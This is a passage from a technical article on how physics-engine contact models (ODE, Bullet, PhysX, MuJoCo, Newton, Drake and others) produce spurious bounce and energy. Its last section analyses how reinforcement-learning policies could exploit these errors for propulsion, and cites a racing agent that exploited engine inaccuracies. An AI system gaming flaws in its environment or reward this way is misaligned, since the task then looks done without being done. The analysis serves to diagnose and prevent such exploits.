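Here $v^+$ is the separation speed at the end of the step and $\beta$ is the fraction of the overlap that the engine tries to remove in one step. For the ball that sank 7.2 mm in a 4 ms step, $\beta = 0.2$ lowers the corrective speed from 1.8 m/s to 0.36 m/s. Catto notes that feeding position error into velocity lets a constraint store energy like a spring.

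The Open Dynamics Engine, or ODE, calls this fraction the error reduction parameter, ERP. ODE's *Manual* gives a default of 0.2 and recommends values between 0.1 and 0.8. A second parameter, constraint force mixing or CFM, makes the contact soft by letting the bodies fall short of the corrective speed in proportion to the contact force $f$:

$$v^+ = \frac{\text{ERP}}{h}\,d_p - \text{CFM}\cdot f$$

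Catto first took ERP and CFM for fudge factors, then showed that together they reproduce a spring and damper. Suppose the engine computes the spring's force from the overlap and speed at the end of the step, a method called implicit Euler:

$$f = k\,(d_p - h\,v^+) - c\,v^+$$

Solving for $v^+$ gives ODE's rule, with

$$\text{ERP} = \frac{hk}{hk+c}, \qquad \text{CFM} = \frac{1}{hk+c}$$

This spring is stable at any stiffness, and a longer time step makes it absorb more energy. For a stiffness of 100,000 N/m, a damping of 600 N·s/m and a time step of 4 ms, $hk$ is 400, so ERP is 0.4 and CFM is 0.001. Halving the time step without changing ERP or CFM keeps the damping at 600 N·s/m but doubles the stiffness to 200,000 N/m. Anyone who shortens the time step to check a result therefore has to recompute both parameters, or the floor's stiffness will change too.

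ODE's documentation describes its contacts as hard, like steel. In single precision the default CFM is $10^{-5}$, which at a 4 ms time step corresponds to a stiffness of 5 million N/m and a damping of 80,000 N·s/m. A 10 kg body on such a contact rests 0.02 mm deep and is heavily overdamped. The stiffness depends on the time step, so the resting depth also depends on it. ODE's manual advises against varying the step during a run because the body would jitter and might gain energy.

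ODE can also limit the speed at which a contact pushes overlapping bodies apart. There is no limit by default, and the manual suggests setting one to stop deeply embedded objects from popping out. Another setting lets bodies sink into each other by a small distance, such as 1 mm, before the correction starts, so that resting contacts don't repeatedly break and re-form.

### Discarding the corrective speed

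A contact can push but can't pull, so once Baumgarte stabilisation has given a body an upward speed, the contact won't slow it down. Bullet, an engine common in games and robotics, has an option called split impulse that avoids this. The solver calculates the corrective velocity separately, uses it to move the bodies apart during the current step, and then discards it. The ball rises out of the floor, but its ordinary velocity doesn't include the speed of that rise. Bullet also has ERP and CFM settings. Documentation reproduced on Rust Digger, a catalogue of Rust software, repeats ODE's conversion formulas for them.

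NVIDIA's PhysX does something similar in two stages. According to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *How are penetration forces calculated in PhysX 4 and 5*, the solver first runs position iterations, which include a Baumgarte term, and moves the bodies with the resulting velocity. It then runs velocity iterations without that term to get the velocity the bodies carry into the next step. The Baumgarte fraction is 0.8 in PhysX 4, while PhysX 5 adapts it. With too few iterations, some of the correction remains in the contact forces that PhysX reports.

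The value of 0.8 fits the ejections that Zhou and colleagues measured in RoboTwin. Clearing 80% of the median overlap in one step requires a speed of 4.3 m/s, close to the 4.36 m/s they measured. This suggests that the objects kept nearly all of the corrective speed, but it isn't proof, since PhysX 5 doesn't clear a fixed fraction of the overlap per step.

*Simulation Tuning*, a guide to NVIDIA's robot-training simulator Isaac Gym, gives a default of four position iterations and one velocity iteration. According to the guide, velocity iterations reduce the energy gained from penetration, but they also make the simulation less stiff and can harm convergence. The guide recommends the TGS solver and calls zero velocity iterations a good default for it. Using zero removes the stage that, according to the forum, keeps the corrective speed out of the next step.

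### PhysX settings in Isaac Gym and Isaac Lab

In PhysX, the rest offset determines how far apart two bodies settle. NVIDIA's *Advanced Collision Detection* describes a contact force that rises smoothly as two shapes approach and balances their weight when the distance between them equals the sum of their rest offsets. A positive sum leaves an air gap, while a negative sum makes the shapes rest overlapped by that amount, which can help when the collision shape is slightly larger than the visible one. Isaac Gym's default rest offset is 1 cm per shape, so two shapes settle 2 cm apart by default. A separate contact offset, 2 cm per shape by default, sets the distance at which the engine starts to generate contact points.

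The maximum depenetration velocity limits the speed that the solver can add to correct overlap. According to *Simulation Tuning*, the PhysX default is 5 m/s, while Isaac Gym uses 100 m/s because a high cap helps to clear overlap when large forces press bodies together. Isaac Gym's default physics step is 1/120 of a second. With that step and a Baumgarte fraction of 0.8, the solver would reach a 5 m/s cap at an overlap of 52 mm, but a 100 m/s cap only at more than a metre, so Isaac Gym's cap has no effect for most robots.

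Isaac Lab, Isaac Gym's successor, leaves the cap on separation speed unset in its source code unless the user supplies a value. According to the documentation for Unity, a game engine, very large values can make collisions unstable and very small ones can leave bodies stuck inside each other. Rapier, a physics engine written in Rust, has a default cap of 3 (3 m/s in a scene measured in metres) to keep deeply overlapping bodies from separating explosively. It also tolerates an overlap of 0.005 (5 mm).

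PhysX has a bounce threshold too, which Isaac Gym sets to 0.2 m/s by default. Contacts that close more slowly than this don't bounce, whatever the material's restitution. An object reaches 0.2 m/s after falling 2 mm, so the threshold keeps a foot that barely leaves the ground from rattling. The threshold applies to bounce from restitution and doesn't limit the speed bodies gain when the engine pushes them out of overlap.

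Isaac Lab's *PhysX Configuration* describes an optional extra stabilisation pass, which it recommends only for simulations that run at fewer than 30 steps per second. The pass corrupts the force magnitudes that contact sensors report. Anyone who uses those readings to look for suspicious contact forces should turn the pass off.

### Moving the bodies directly

A position-based engine first moves every body as if nothing were in the way. It then pushes overlapping bodies apart and calculates each body's velocity from the distance it travelled during the step. Brax, a simulator that Google researchers wrote in JAX, has a positional backend of this type. Newton includes one called XPBD (extended position-based dynamics), which by default runs two rounds of correction per step with a contact relaxation factor of 0.8.

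The ball is again 1 mm above the floor and about to travel 8.2 mm in 4 ms. If the engine has registered the contact in advance and each of two rounds clears 80% of the remaining overlap, the ball ends the step 0.29 mm deep. It has moved down 1.29 mm, so its new velocity is 0.32 m/s downward, and it has nearly stopped. If the ball instead starts the step at rest but 7.2 mm deep, perhaps because the engine missed the contact or someone placed it there, the same two rounds lift it by 6.9 mm and give it an upward velocity of about 1.7 m/s. A position-based engine can therefore handle an ordinary landing gently and still eject a body that starts a step inside another.

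A contact has no spring in this scheme, so how far a resting body sinks in depends on how much overlap the solver leaves after its last round. Restitution needs a separate calculation. According to NVIDIA's *USD Schemas*, the XPBD solver can simulate elastic collisions by adjusting velocities after it has solved for positions. Newton turns this adjustment off by default.

### Pressure over an area

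All the methods so far apply force at separate contact points. If a cube tips slightly, one corner may stop touching, and the force there disappears. Drake's hydroelastic model instead computes the force from the whole area of contact. Each compliant body has an imaginary pressure inside it, which is zero at the surface and rises with depth. Where two bodies overlap, the engine finds the surface on which their pressures are equal and adds up the pressure over that surface. *Velocity Level Approximation of Pressure Field Contact Patches* (2021) adapts this to engines that solve for velocity at each step. Its intended uses include padded grippers and robots with soft surfaces.

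Drake's *Estimation of Hydroelastic Parameters* compares such a body to an elastic foundation, a bed of springs side by side, with an elastic modulus $E$ and a thickness $H$. For a flat face of area $A$ pressed against something rigid,

$$f = \frac{E\,A}{H}\,d_p$$

The bell pepper in Drake's example has a modulus of 50,000 pascals. If it were 5 cm thick, weighed 100 g and rested on a flat face of 10 cm², it would sink 1 mm. On a face of 2 cm², it would sink 5 mm. A round body's contact area grows as it sinks, so the force grows with the square of the depth, and quadrupling the weight only doubles the depth.

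Newton's *Collisions* describes a hydroelastic option with a default stiffness of $10^{10}$, which the engine multiplies by the contact area, so a 50 kg robot standing on a 100 cm² sole would sink only about 0.005 mm. The option works only if both shapes enable it and are solid volumes. It excludes infinite planes and heightfields, the usual way to model flat ground and terrain, so a robot walking on ordinary simulated ground uses point contacts even if its feet are hydroelastic.

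### One scene, several contact laws

Disney Research, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA maintain the physics engine Newton, and according to NVIDIA's *Newton Physics Backend* it is now an alternative to PhysX in the simulator Isaac Sim. Newton users can run the same scene with different solvers, but the contact settings don't mean the same thing in each.

By default, every shape in Newton has a contact stiffness of 2,500 and a damping of 100. Newton's SemiImplicit and Featherstone solvers use these values for a penalty spring, so on one contact point a 1 kg body would rest 3.9 mm deep and a 10 kg body 39 mm deep. The MuJoCo solver converts them into MuJoCo's default solref, and with default solimp both bodies rest 0.37 mm deep. The XPBD solver doesn't use them. A robot can therefore sink much deeper under one solver than under another, even if the user hasn't edited the model.

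Restitution has the opposite limitation, since Newton's documentation lists it for XPBD only. In *Physics Material Restitution in Newton Physics in 6.0.1*, an Isaac Sim user reports almost no bounce after dropping a sphere from 1 m with restitution set to 1 in a scene configured for MuJoCo. Isaac Lab's *Solver Comparison* seems to conflict with this, because it warns that Newton's MuJoCo solver has no bounce threshold, so feet may chatter on flat ground until the user lowers the restitution. One user's report isn't conclusive, but it agrees with Newton's documentation.

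Kamino, another Newton solver, treats contact as hard and uses Baumgarte stabilisation, with the fraction set to 0.01 for contacts in Isaac Lab's source code. If Kamino applies the fraction in the standard way, the ball that is 7.2 mm deep gets a corrective speed of 0.018 m/s, compared with 0.36 m/s at ODE's default and 1.44 m/s in PhysX 4. The ball would come out gently, but its overlap would shrink by only 1% per step and take 69 steps to halve. Isaac Lab's *Kamino Solver* also lists a penetration margin of 0.001 mm.

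These settings can determine whether training succeeds. According to a comment in Isaac Lab's configuration code for Newton, contact on triangle-mesh terrain needs a nonzero margin, such as 1 cm, to be stable. Without one, lightweight robots fail to learn to walk on rough ground. Newton adds the margins of the two shapes, so a foot and terrain that each have a 1 cm margin settle 2 cm apart.

Genesis World and MuJoCo both set contact softness with a time constant and a damping ratio, so the table below lists them together. In the table, "No separate cap" means the exit speed depends only on the contact law and the overlap.

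| Engine and contact model | What sets the depth at rest | What sets the push | What limits the exit speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo, Genesis | Time constant, damping ratio and impedance | An acceleration that closes the overlap | Damping; no separate cap |
| Newton, SemiImplicit and Featherstone | Load divided by stiffness | Overlap and closing speed | Damping; no separate cap |
| Drake, point contact | Load divided by the pair's combined stiffness | Overlap, scaled by closing speed | One divided by the dissipation |
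| Drake, hydroelastic | Load, modulus, thickness and contact area | Pressure added up over the contact patch | One divided by the dissipation |
| JaxSim | Load and stiffness, through a 3/2-power spring | Overlap and closing speed | Damping; no separate cap |
| ODE | Load, ERP, CFM and time step | A fraction of the overlap per step, 0.2 by default | An optional cap, infinite by default |
| Bullet with split impulse | Load, ERP, CFM and time step | A separate velocity that only moves the bodies apart | The solver discards the corrective velocity |
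| PhysX | Rest offset | A fraction of the overlap per step, 0.8 in PhysX 4 | Velocity iterations, and a cap of 5 m/s (100 m/s in Isaac Gym) |
| Rapier | Tolerated overlap, 5 mm by default | A corrective velocity | A cap of 3 m/s by default |
| Newton, Kamino | Penetration margin, 0.001 mm by default | A fraction of the overlap per step, 0.01 by default | The small fraction; no separate cap |
| Newton, XPBD | Overlap left after the last round of correction | A change of position in each round | Overlap cleared, divided by the time step |

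## Where do unintended bounce and extra energy come from?

Unintended bounce can come from too little damping, the length of the time step, overlap that formed without resistance, or the speed an engine adds to separate overlapping bodies. Most of the calculations below use a 1 kg body on a penalty spring with a stiffness of 100,000 N/m. Its natural frequency, $\omega=\sqrt{k/m}$, is 316 radians per second. The calculations neglect gravity except where it changes the answer.

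### Too little damping

While the body touches the floor, its penetration depth $x$ obeys

$$\ddot x + 2\zeta\omega\,\dot x + \omega^2 x = 0$$

where $\zeta$ is the damping ratio. A body that arrives at speed $v$ therefore follows

$$x(t) = \frac{v}{\omega_d}\,e^{-\zeta\omega t}\sin(\omega_d t), \qquad \omega_d = \omega\sqrt{1-\zeta^2}$$

The overlap returns to zero after half an oscillation, at $t=\pi/\omega_d$. By then the exponential has reduced the speed, and the restitution is

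$$\varepsilon = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\pi\zeta}{\sqrt{1-\zeta^2}}\right)$$

This formula is common in textbooks and papers, but it gives the wrong answer for most physics engines. Schwager and Pöschel point out in *Coefficient of restitution and linear dashpot model revisited* that it includes the last part of the contact, when the damper pulls the bodies together. An engine that forbids pulling ends the contact when the force reaches zero, so the body keeps speed that the pull would have removed. With critical damping, for example, the force reaches zero at $t=2/\omega$, when the body is moving outward at $v/e^2$, or 13.5% of its approach speed $v$.

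| Damping ratio | Restitution if the contact can pull | Restitution if it can only push | Energy returned if it can only push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 9% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.135 | 2% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.2% |

The difference is small for lightly damped contacts and large for heavily damped ones. A modeller who wants a restitution of 0.16 and uses the textbook formula will choose a damping ratio of 0.5. In an engine where contact forces cannot pull, the body then bounces at nearly twice the intended speed, with more than three times the intended energy. No amount of damping removes the bounce completely in this model, though it is already hard to see at a damping ratio of 2.

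Gravity can remove this bounce. As a body rises out of the floor, its weight slows it, so the contact can keep pushing gently while the body decelerates. The body leaves the floor only if the damper would have to slow it faster than gravity does. On the example floor with critical damping, a body that lands at less than about 0.7 m/s settles without bouncing. MuJoCo's default contact has a natural frequency of only 50 radians per second, which raises the limit to roughly 4 m/s, the speed of a fall from 80 cm. *Coefficient of restitution of a linear dashpot on a rigid surface* (Bartz, 2022) found the same dependence on speed for a bouncing ball and showed that it noticeably affects the last few bounces, when the ball is slow.

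With MuJoCo's default settings, a body that simply falls barely bounces. Lowering the damping ratio in solref to 0.5 gives a restitution of about 0.3 in a fast impact. A joint that pulls a foot upward can also cause some bounce, because it counteracts the gravity that would otherwise hold the foot in contact.

### Finite time steps

The formulas above treat time as continuous, but an engine computes the contact force once per step and holds it constant until the next step, so the force is always slightly out of date. How much energy this adds or removes depends on the integrator, the rule that updates positions and velocities.

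The simplest rule, explicit Euler, updates both from their old values:

$$v' = v - h\omega^2 x, \qquad x' = x + h v$$

Here $v$ is the speed at which the overlap grows. The energy of the body and an undamped spring is proportional to $v^2+\omega^2x^2$. Squaring the two updates and adding them, the cross terms cancel and leave

$$v'^2 + \omega^2 x'^2 = (1 + h^2\omega^2)\,(v^2 + \omega^2 x^2)$$

The energy grows by the same factor at every step. For the example body and a time step of 2 ms, $h^2\omega^2$ is 0.4, so the factor is 1.4. The bounce lasts five or six steps, and the body leaves with six to seven times the kinetic energy it arrived with. Problems like this are why MuJoCo doesn't offer explicit Euler, and its manual calls the semi-implicit version strictly better.

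Semi-implicit Euler is the usual update rule described earlier, which moves the body with its new velocity:

$$v' = v - h\omega^2 x, \qquad x' = x + h v'$$

This small change stops the steady growth. The energy is still not constant, but a closely related quantity is:

$$v^2 + \omega^2x^2 - h\omega^2 x v$$

Substituting the two updates into this expression confirms that it has the same value before and after each step. It also shows how much energy a bounce can gain. The engine first notices the contact when the body is already some way into the floor, at a depth of $\varphi v h$, where $\varphi$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on when during the step the body crossed the surface. When the body leaves at speed $u$, it overshoots the surface in the same way, by $\psi u h$. Setting the conserved quantity at entry equal to its value at exit gives the ratio of outgoing to incoming kinetic energy:

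$$\frac{u^2}{v^2} = \frac{1-h^2\omega^2\,\varphi(1-\varphi)}{1-h^2\omega^2\,\psi(1-\psi)}$$

Since $\varphi(1-\varphi)$ is at most 1/4, the ratio lies between $1-h^2\omega^2/4$ and its reciprocal. For the example body at 2 ms, these limits are 0.90 and 1.11. The true range is narrower because the moment of entry determines the moment of exit. Stepping through the bounce for every possible entry gives a range of 0.96 to 1.05.

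| Time step | $h^2\omega^2$ | Limits from the formula | Actual range of energy returned | Average over entry times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 0.1 | 0.98 to 1.03 | 0.99 to 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 2 ms | 0.4 | 0.90 to 1.11 | 0.96 to 1.05 | 1.00 |
| 4 ms | 1.6 | 0.60 to 1.67 | 0.65 to 1.54 | 1.06 |
| 5 ms | 2.5 | 0.38 to 2.67 | 0.44 to 2.25 | 1.23 |

With a 2 ms time step, gains and losses cancel almost exactly if the body lands at random moments. A controller could gain energy only by timing its landings to a fraction of a step. With a 5 ms step, the average bounce adds 23%, so even a body that lands at random moments gains energy. The 5 ms step still satisfies the usual stability condition, $h<2/\omega$, which allows steps of up to 6.3 ms here. But that condition guarantees stability only for a spring that stays attached, and a contact spring attaches and detaches at every bounce.

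The error also doesn't grow steadily with the time step. When the contact lasts a whole number of steps, as it does for this body at 3.16 ms and 4.47 ms, the spring returns exactly the energy it received, no matter when within a step the body lands. Someone who tests a time step near one of these values could conclude that the contact conserves energy, then change the mass of a foot and find that it doesn't.

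A short enough time step nearly eliminates the energy error. *Consistent control of energy dissipation in non-spherical particle contact* simulates an undamped impact with a step of 2 microseconds and reports an energy error that peaks at 4.4 parts per million at the deepest overlap and returns almost to zero at separation. *The semi-explicit nonsmooth Newmark time integrator for robust unilateral contact* (2026), which simulates materials breaking into fragments, finds that penalty contact errors level off between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-7}$ at small time steps, and that stiffer springs are less accurate. But training a robot with steps a thousand times shorter than usual would be far too slow.

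Better integrators offer only limited help. Implicit Euler, the method behind ERP and CFM, is stable but removes energy. For the example body at 2 ms, an undamped spring returns only a sixth to a third of the energy, when it should return all of it. *Energy-Controllable Time Integration for Elastodynamic Contact* (You, Zheng and Li, 2026) objects that this loss is hard for users to control because it depends on the time step as well as the material. The paper's method adjusts the velocity update to hit an energy target. In a test that corrected at most one step in three, the method could miss the last correction before a ball left the ground, and the ball rebounded higher.

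Methods that conserve energy well in smooth motion can fail to do so when an object hits a hard surface. Kaufman and Pai (2010), in *Geometric Numerical Integration of Inequality Constrained, Nonsmooth Hamiltonian Systems*, simulated a point mass dropped from a height of 1 onto a rigid floor, using the implicit midpoint rule, which averages the old and new states. Within the same run, some bounces lost energy and others gained it, depending on the time step and on where the mass was when it reached the floor. Applying the contact force at the end of the step removed the gains, but the losses still varied with the starting height. They also simulated a pogo stick made of two masses and a spring, using a standard method that stops at each collision and reflects the velocity. The energy stayed within bounds for 546 simulated seconds and then blew up, which a short test would have missed.

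### When damping adds energy

Damping is supposed to remove energy, but a damping force that an engine holds constant for too long can reverse a body's motion. With semi-implicit Euler, a penalty spring with damping $c$ changes the speed in the first step of contact to

$$v' = v\left(1-\frac{ch}{m}\right) - h\omega^2 x$$

If $ch/m$ is more than 1, the damper alone makes the body bounce, and if it is more than 2, the body leaves faster than it arrived.

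Critical damping for the example body is 632 N·s/m. At a time step of 2 ms, $ch/m$ is 1.26, and the body rebounds at 0.26 to 0.66 of its approach speed, compared with 0.135 in continuous time. The error is much larger for a light object on the same floor. If a 100 g foot lands at 1 m/s, the initial damping force is 632 N. At a step of 1.5 ms, which is short enough to satisfy Catto's rule of four steps per oscillation, that force makes the foot rebound at 8.5 m/s or more. Its energy rises from 0.05 J to at least 3.6 J. Catto's rule doesn't prevent this because it is based only on the spring, not the damper. An engine that evaluates the damping force at the end of the step avoids this error.

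MuJoCo scales damping with mass, so light bodies aren't especially prone to unintended bounce. For a critically damped contact with time constant $\tau$ and timestep $h$, the damper multiplies the approach speed by $1-2h/\tau$ in the first step. This helps explain why refsafe doesn't allow $\tau$ below $2h$. At that limit, the damper can just stop the body within one step but can't reverse it. The spring then adds a rebound of up to a quarter of the approach speed.

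Turning refsafe off, or using the direct format, removes this protection. At a time step of 2 ms, the direct setting (−250000, −1000) describes a critically damped contact with a time constant of 2 ms, which should not bounce. Under the semi-implicit rule, however, a body leaves the contact at roughly one to two times its approach speed, so its kinetic energy can quadruple.

In September 2026 MuJoCo gained an optional integrator, called discrete, that evaluates the contact's spring and damper at the end of the step. The first step of contact becomes

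$$v' = \frac{v-h\omega^2x}{1+2\zeta\omega h+h^2\omega^2}$$

Damping can no longer reverse the motion, because it appears only in the denominator. The spring can still reverse it if $h\omega^2x$ exceeds $v$. The overlap at first contact is at most $vh$, so this requires $h\omega>1$. In MuJoCo's terms, the time constant times the damping ratio must be less than the time step, and the manual gives the same condition for rebound. With refsafe on, the integrator replaces such a contact with the stiffest spring that has no restitution at that time step. The manual describes the integrator as new and subject to change.

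### Overlap without work

To push a body into a spring, something has to do work, and the spring can return no more than that work. A simulator can also place a body inside another directly, so that the spring starts out compressed although nothing compressed it. The spring's energy is

$$E=\tfrac12k\delta^2$$

for an initial overlap $\delta$. On the example floor, 1 cm of overlap holds 5 J. Without damping the body leaves at $\omega\delta$, or 3.2 m/s, and rises about half a metre.

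This can happen whenever software sets positions without checking for contact. For example, a training program might reset a robot to a random pose with one foot slightly below the ground, or a script might move an object to a new place on a table and get the height wrong by a few millimetres. The energy may also appear later. MuJoCo can start objects in a sleeping state, which saves computing time by leaving them out of the simulation until an awake object touches them. According to the manual, a sleeping object can start out deeply overlapping another object. If it overlaps the floor, the contact generates no force until something wakes the object, so a robot could release the energy with a light touch.

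Damping reduces the launch speed but doesn't prevent a launch. A critically damped body that starts at rest at depth $\delta$ follows

$$x(t)=\delta(1+\omega t)\,e^{-\omega t}$$

Its outward speed peaks at $t=1/\omega$, when the contact force reaches zero. The speed at that moment is

$$u=\frac{\omega\delta}{e}$$

where $e$ is 2.718. On the example floor this is 1.2 m/s for 1 cm of overlap, and the body keeps 13.5% of the 5 J.

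With MuJoCo's default contact settings, the same overlap produces a speed of 0.18 m/s. A body overlapping a wall leaves at that speed because gravity doesn't oppose the motion. A body overlapping a floor rises at up to 0.18 m/s but doesn't leave the floor, because gravity slows it while the contact keeps pushing weakly until it comes to rest at its usual depth. A reset error of 1 cm therefore causes only slow motion under the default settings.

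Stiffer settings can make the body bounce off the floor. With a time constant of 4 ms, the continuous formula gives a rebound speed of 0.92 m/s. At a time step of 2 ms, the body rebounds even faster because the engine holds the large initial force for a full step before damping begins to act. The body reaches 1.25 m/s in that one step and then leaves the floor. It has 85% more energy than the formula predicts, and refsafe permits this setting.

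A body that approaches fast can also overlap by up to $vh$ before any contact force resists it. At that depth, a penalty spring stores $h^2\omega^2$ times the body's kinetic energy, or an extra 40% for the example body at a 2 ms time step. Semi-implicit Euler removes most of this extra energy during the rest of the bounce, which is why the range for that case reached only 1.05. It removes no comparable share after a reset, when the body starts at rest and an undamped spring returns nearly all of the 5 J.

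MuJoCo can prevent some of this overlap with an optional feature called speculative contacts. It estimates when two bodies will meet during the coming step, then slows them so that they end the step at the contact surface. This works for fast approaches but not for resets, because the bodies already overlap when the step begins.

### Speed that clears overlap

Engines that use Baumgarte stabilisation can launch a body without a compressed spring because they set the separation speed directly, at $u=\beta\delta/h$, where $\beta$ is the correction factor, $\delta$ is the overlap and $h$ is the time step. With a 1 cm overlap and $\beta=0.2$, a simulator running at 60 steps per second pushes a 1 kg body out at 0.12 m/s, which adds 0.007 J. With a 2 ms time step, the speed is 1 m/s and the added energy is 0.5 J. Shortening the time step usually reduces numerical errors, but here it makes the energy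 error about 70 times larger.

The result is different if the overlap comes from a landing. The depth is then $\varphi vh$, and the time step cancels:

$$u=\frac{\beta\,\varphi v h}{h}=\beta\varphi v$$

The restitution is at most $\beta$, however short the step. With $\beta=0.2$, a body with no intended bounce rebounds at up to a fifth of its approach speed. With PhysX 4's value of 0.8, it could rebound at up to four fifths of that speed if the velocity iterations didn't remove the correction. The falling ball in the first example had $\varphi=0.88$, so clearing its whole overlap at once gave a restitution of 0.88.

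Developers know about this bounce and sometimes accept it. *Kinetix* (2024), a physics engine for reinforcement learning, adds a separation speed proportional to the overlap so that resting objects don't slowly sink into each other. According to its documentation, this introduces some bounce and can slightly raise the restitution of collisions. In a comparison of solvers for the game engine Box2D (2024), Catto writes that Baumgarte stabilisation needs little computation but is crude, and that it can create energy and jitter without careful tuning. *Uncertainty Quantification Study of a Re-entry Breakup* (2026) describes the same trade-off for colliding debris, where the correction recovers strongly from overlap but adds unphysical energy.

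Some formulations correct an acceleration instead of a velocity, so that the overlap decays like the displacement of a damped spring. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that gains too large for the time step make this correction unstable. With critical damping, semi-implicit Euler is stable only while $h\omega$ is below 0.83, compared with 2 for an undamped spring.

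Catto's comparison also covers methods similar to Bullet's split impulse and PhysX's velocity iterations, both of which remove the extra speed. Catto calls the additional velocity pass relaxation, and says it takes a lot of computation but dramatically improves the simulation.

A correction that leaves velocity unchanged still adds some energy, because it moves a body to clear the overlap. Lifting a 1 kg body 1 cm out of the floor raises its potential energy by 0.1 J. That is a fifth of what Baumgarte stabilisation adds at 2 ms, but a controller could gain this energy repeatedly if it found a way to sink without losing the same amount. *Particle Merging-and-Splitting* (2021) notes that position correction can also remove energy, and that it can push a particle into a new collision with a neighbour.

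### Restitution laws and friction

Some engines let the user set the coefficient of restitution directly. Under the usual rule, Newton's law of restitution, this number is the ratio of separation speed to approach speed. A value below 1 guarantees a loss of energy in a head-on impact without friction, but it may not in an oblique impact with friction.

A naive friction rule, for example, can add energy to a collision. Suppose a 1 kg point mass hits the floor at 2 m/s while sliding sideways at 1 m/s, with a restitution of 0.8 and a friction coefficient of 1. The mass rebounds at 1.6 m/s, so the floor must supply a normal impulse of 3.6 N·s. If the simulator sets the friction impulse to the friction coefficient times the normal impulse, it is also 3.6 N·s, and it changes the sideways velocity from 1 m/s to −2.6 m/s. The kinetic energy rises from 2.5 J to 4.7 J. Real friction would have stopped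 acting in that direction once the sliding stopped.

*Resolving Kane's Puzzle in Oblique Collisions of Rigid Bodies* (2025) analyses this rule, which it attributes to Whittaker. Its formulas show that energy increases once friction reverses the direction of sliding and makes the sliding faster than it was before the collision. The puzzle is named after Kane, whose example was a double pendulum striking a surface.

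Stopping friction at the right moment removes the error for a point mass, but not always for linked bodies. When a jointed leg hits the ground, a sideways impulse at the foot also changes the foot's vertical speed. Newton's restitution law fixes the final vertical speed regardless, and the normal impulse must do whatever work is needed to reach it. *Frictional Impacts in Multibody Systems* (2021) finds that the law can therefore give energetically inconsistent results in contacts with friction.

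Poisson's alternative defines restitution as the impulse during the separation phase of the impact divided by the impulse during the compression phase. *Frictional Impacts in Multibody Systems* says that this can increase kinetic energy too, whereas *The Painleve paradox in contact mechanics* (2016) cites proofs that Poisson's law is consistent. They may disagree because they assume different friction models. Stronge's definition avoids the question by comparing the work done by the normal force in the two phases. If the contact returns less normal work than it absorbed, the impact must lose energy.

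Measured bounce also depends on how restitution is defined. For a single simulated oblique impact, *Consistent control of energy dissipation in non-spherical particle contact* gets a restitution of 0.496 from the normal velocity at the contact point and 0.714 from the total energy.

### Stored or created

With too little damping, the contact returns too much of the energy stored in it. The other mechanisms create energy, though the time step can also destroy it. For example, a robot's motors supply the 5 J if they press its foot 1 cm into the example floor, but a reset that places the foot at the same depth creates that energy.

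The mechanisms respond differently when a user halves the time step and leaves every other setting alone.

| Source of the bounce | Stored or created | Effect of halving the time step |
|---|---|---|
| Too little damping | Stored | Little change |
| Force held constant over a step | Created or destroyed | Usually shrinks |
| Penalty spring after a reset | Created | Little change |
| Baumgarte correction after a reset | Created | Launch speed doubles |
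| Baumgarte correction after a landing | Created | No change on average |
| Restitution law with friction | Created | Little change |

An engine can create energy during a landing even when the body's total energy falls. When a body lands on a hard contact, the engine first removes all of its downward speed and then adds the Baumgarte correction, which produces all of the upward motion. With $\beta=0.2$ the body leaves with at most 4% of the energy it arrived with, so comparing the energy before and after the landing shows a large loss.

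## How can a policy turn these forces into propulsion or stability?

On a flat floor, the normal force points straight up, so it can lift a robot but can't push it forward. A policy rewarded for forward speed must convert this lift into forward motion or find a contact with a tilted normal. A policy rewarded for staying upright or holding an object can use contact errors that add no energy. Researchers have observed some of these strategies in simulation, while others are inferences from the mechanics.

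### From an upward push to forward motion

Friction lets a foot push backward with at most the friction coefficient times the normal force. Spurious bounce doesn't raise the average limit over a stride, because the vertical forces on a robot that stays at about the same height must average to its weight. But the bounce does save the legs some work. A robot that leaves the ground with an upward speed of 1 m/s stays in the air for about 0.2 seconds and, at a forward speed of 2 m/s, travels 41 cm before landing.

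A tilted normal pushes the robot forward directly. If the engine gives a body a speed $u$ along a normal that leans forward by an angle $\theta$ from the vertical, the body gets

$$v_x = u\sin\theta, \qquad v_z = u\cos\theta$$

An engine that removes a fifth of a 1 cm overlap in a 2 ms step pushes the body out at 1 m/s. If the push is tilted 20° forward from vertical, the body leaves at 0.34 m/s forward and 0.94 m/s upward, and lands about 6.5 cm ahead.

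Contact normals can tilt because engines usually separate overlapping bodies along the shortest path. If a foot has sunk 10 mm below the top of a step and is 6 mm inside its vertical face, the engine pushes the foot out sideways, whereas a real step would have held it up. This example is an inference, but the evolved soft creatures that used the floor's corrective pushes to drift show that a search can find this general kind of propulsion.

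### Tapping the floor

A policy might also collect a small energy gain at each of many impacts. Take the 1 kg body on the undamped penalty floor, landing at 1 m/s with a time step of 2 ms. It brings 0.5 J to each impact, and the bound derived earlier allows a gain of at most 11%. At 25 impacts a second, the power is

$$P = 0.11 \times 0.5\ \text{J} \times 25\ \text{s}^{-1} \approx 1.4\ \text{W},$$

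enough to lift the body 14 cm every second. The bound is generous, though. The largest gain that actually occurs at this time step is 5%, or 0.6 W, and landings at random moments gain nothing on average. With a 5 ms step, the average gain of 23% would supply 2.9 W without any careful timing.

Tapping this fast also requires motor work. A body that leaves the floor at 1 m/s lands fewer than five times a second if only gravity brings it back. To return it in 30 ms, a motor has to push it down with about 57 N. The motor then does 11 W of work on the way down and absorbs as much on the way up. If the reward subtracts the motor's positive work, the penalty for tapping is about eight times the reward it earns.

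A damping ratio of about 0.017 cancels even the full 11% gain, and most contact settings have far more damping than that. Energy gain from tapping is an inference, and it is unlikely unless contacts are nearly undamped or time steps are coarse.

Training can produce rapid oscillation when nothing discourages it. *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing* (2026) describes a racing agent that switched instantly between the limits of its actuators, because inaccuracies in the physics engine meant this had no downside. Adding a penalty on oscillation stopped this. The error involved actuators rather than contact, but a reward without such a penalty would not discourage rapid foot tapping either.

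### Pressing, releasing and wedging

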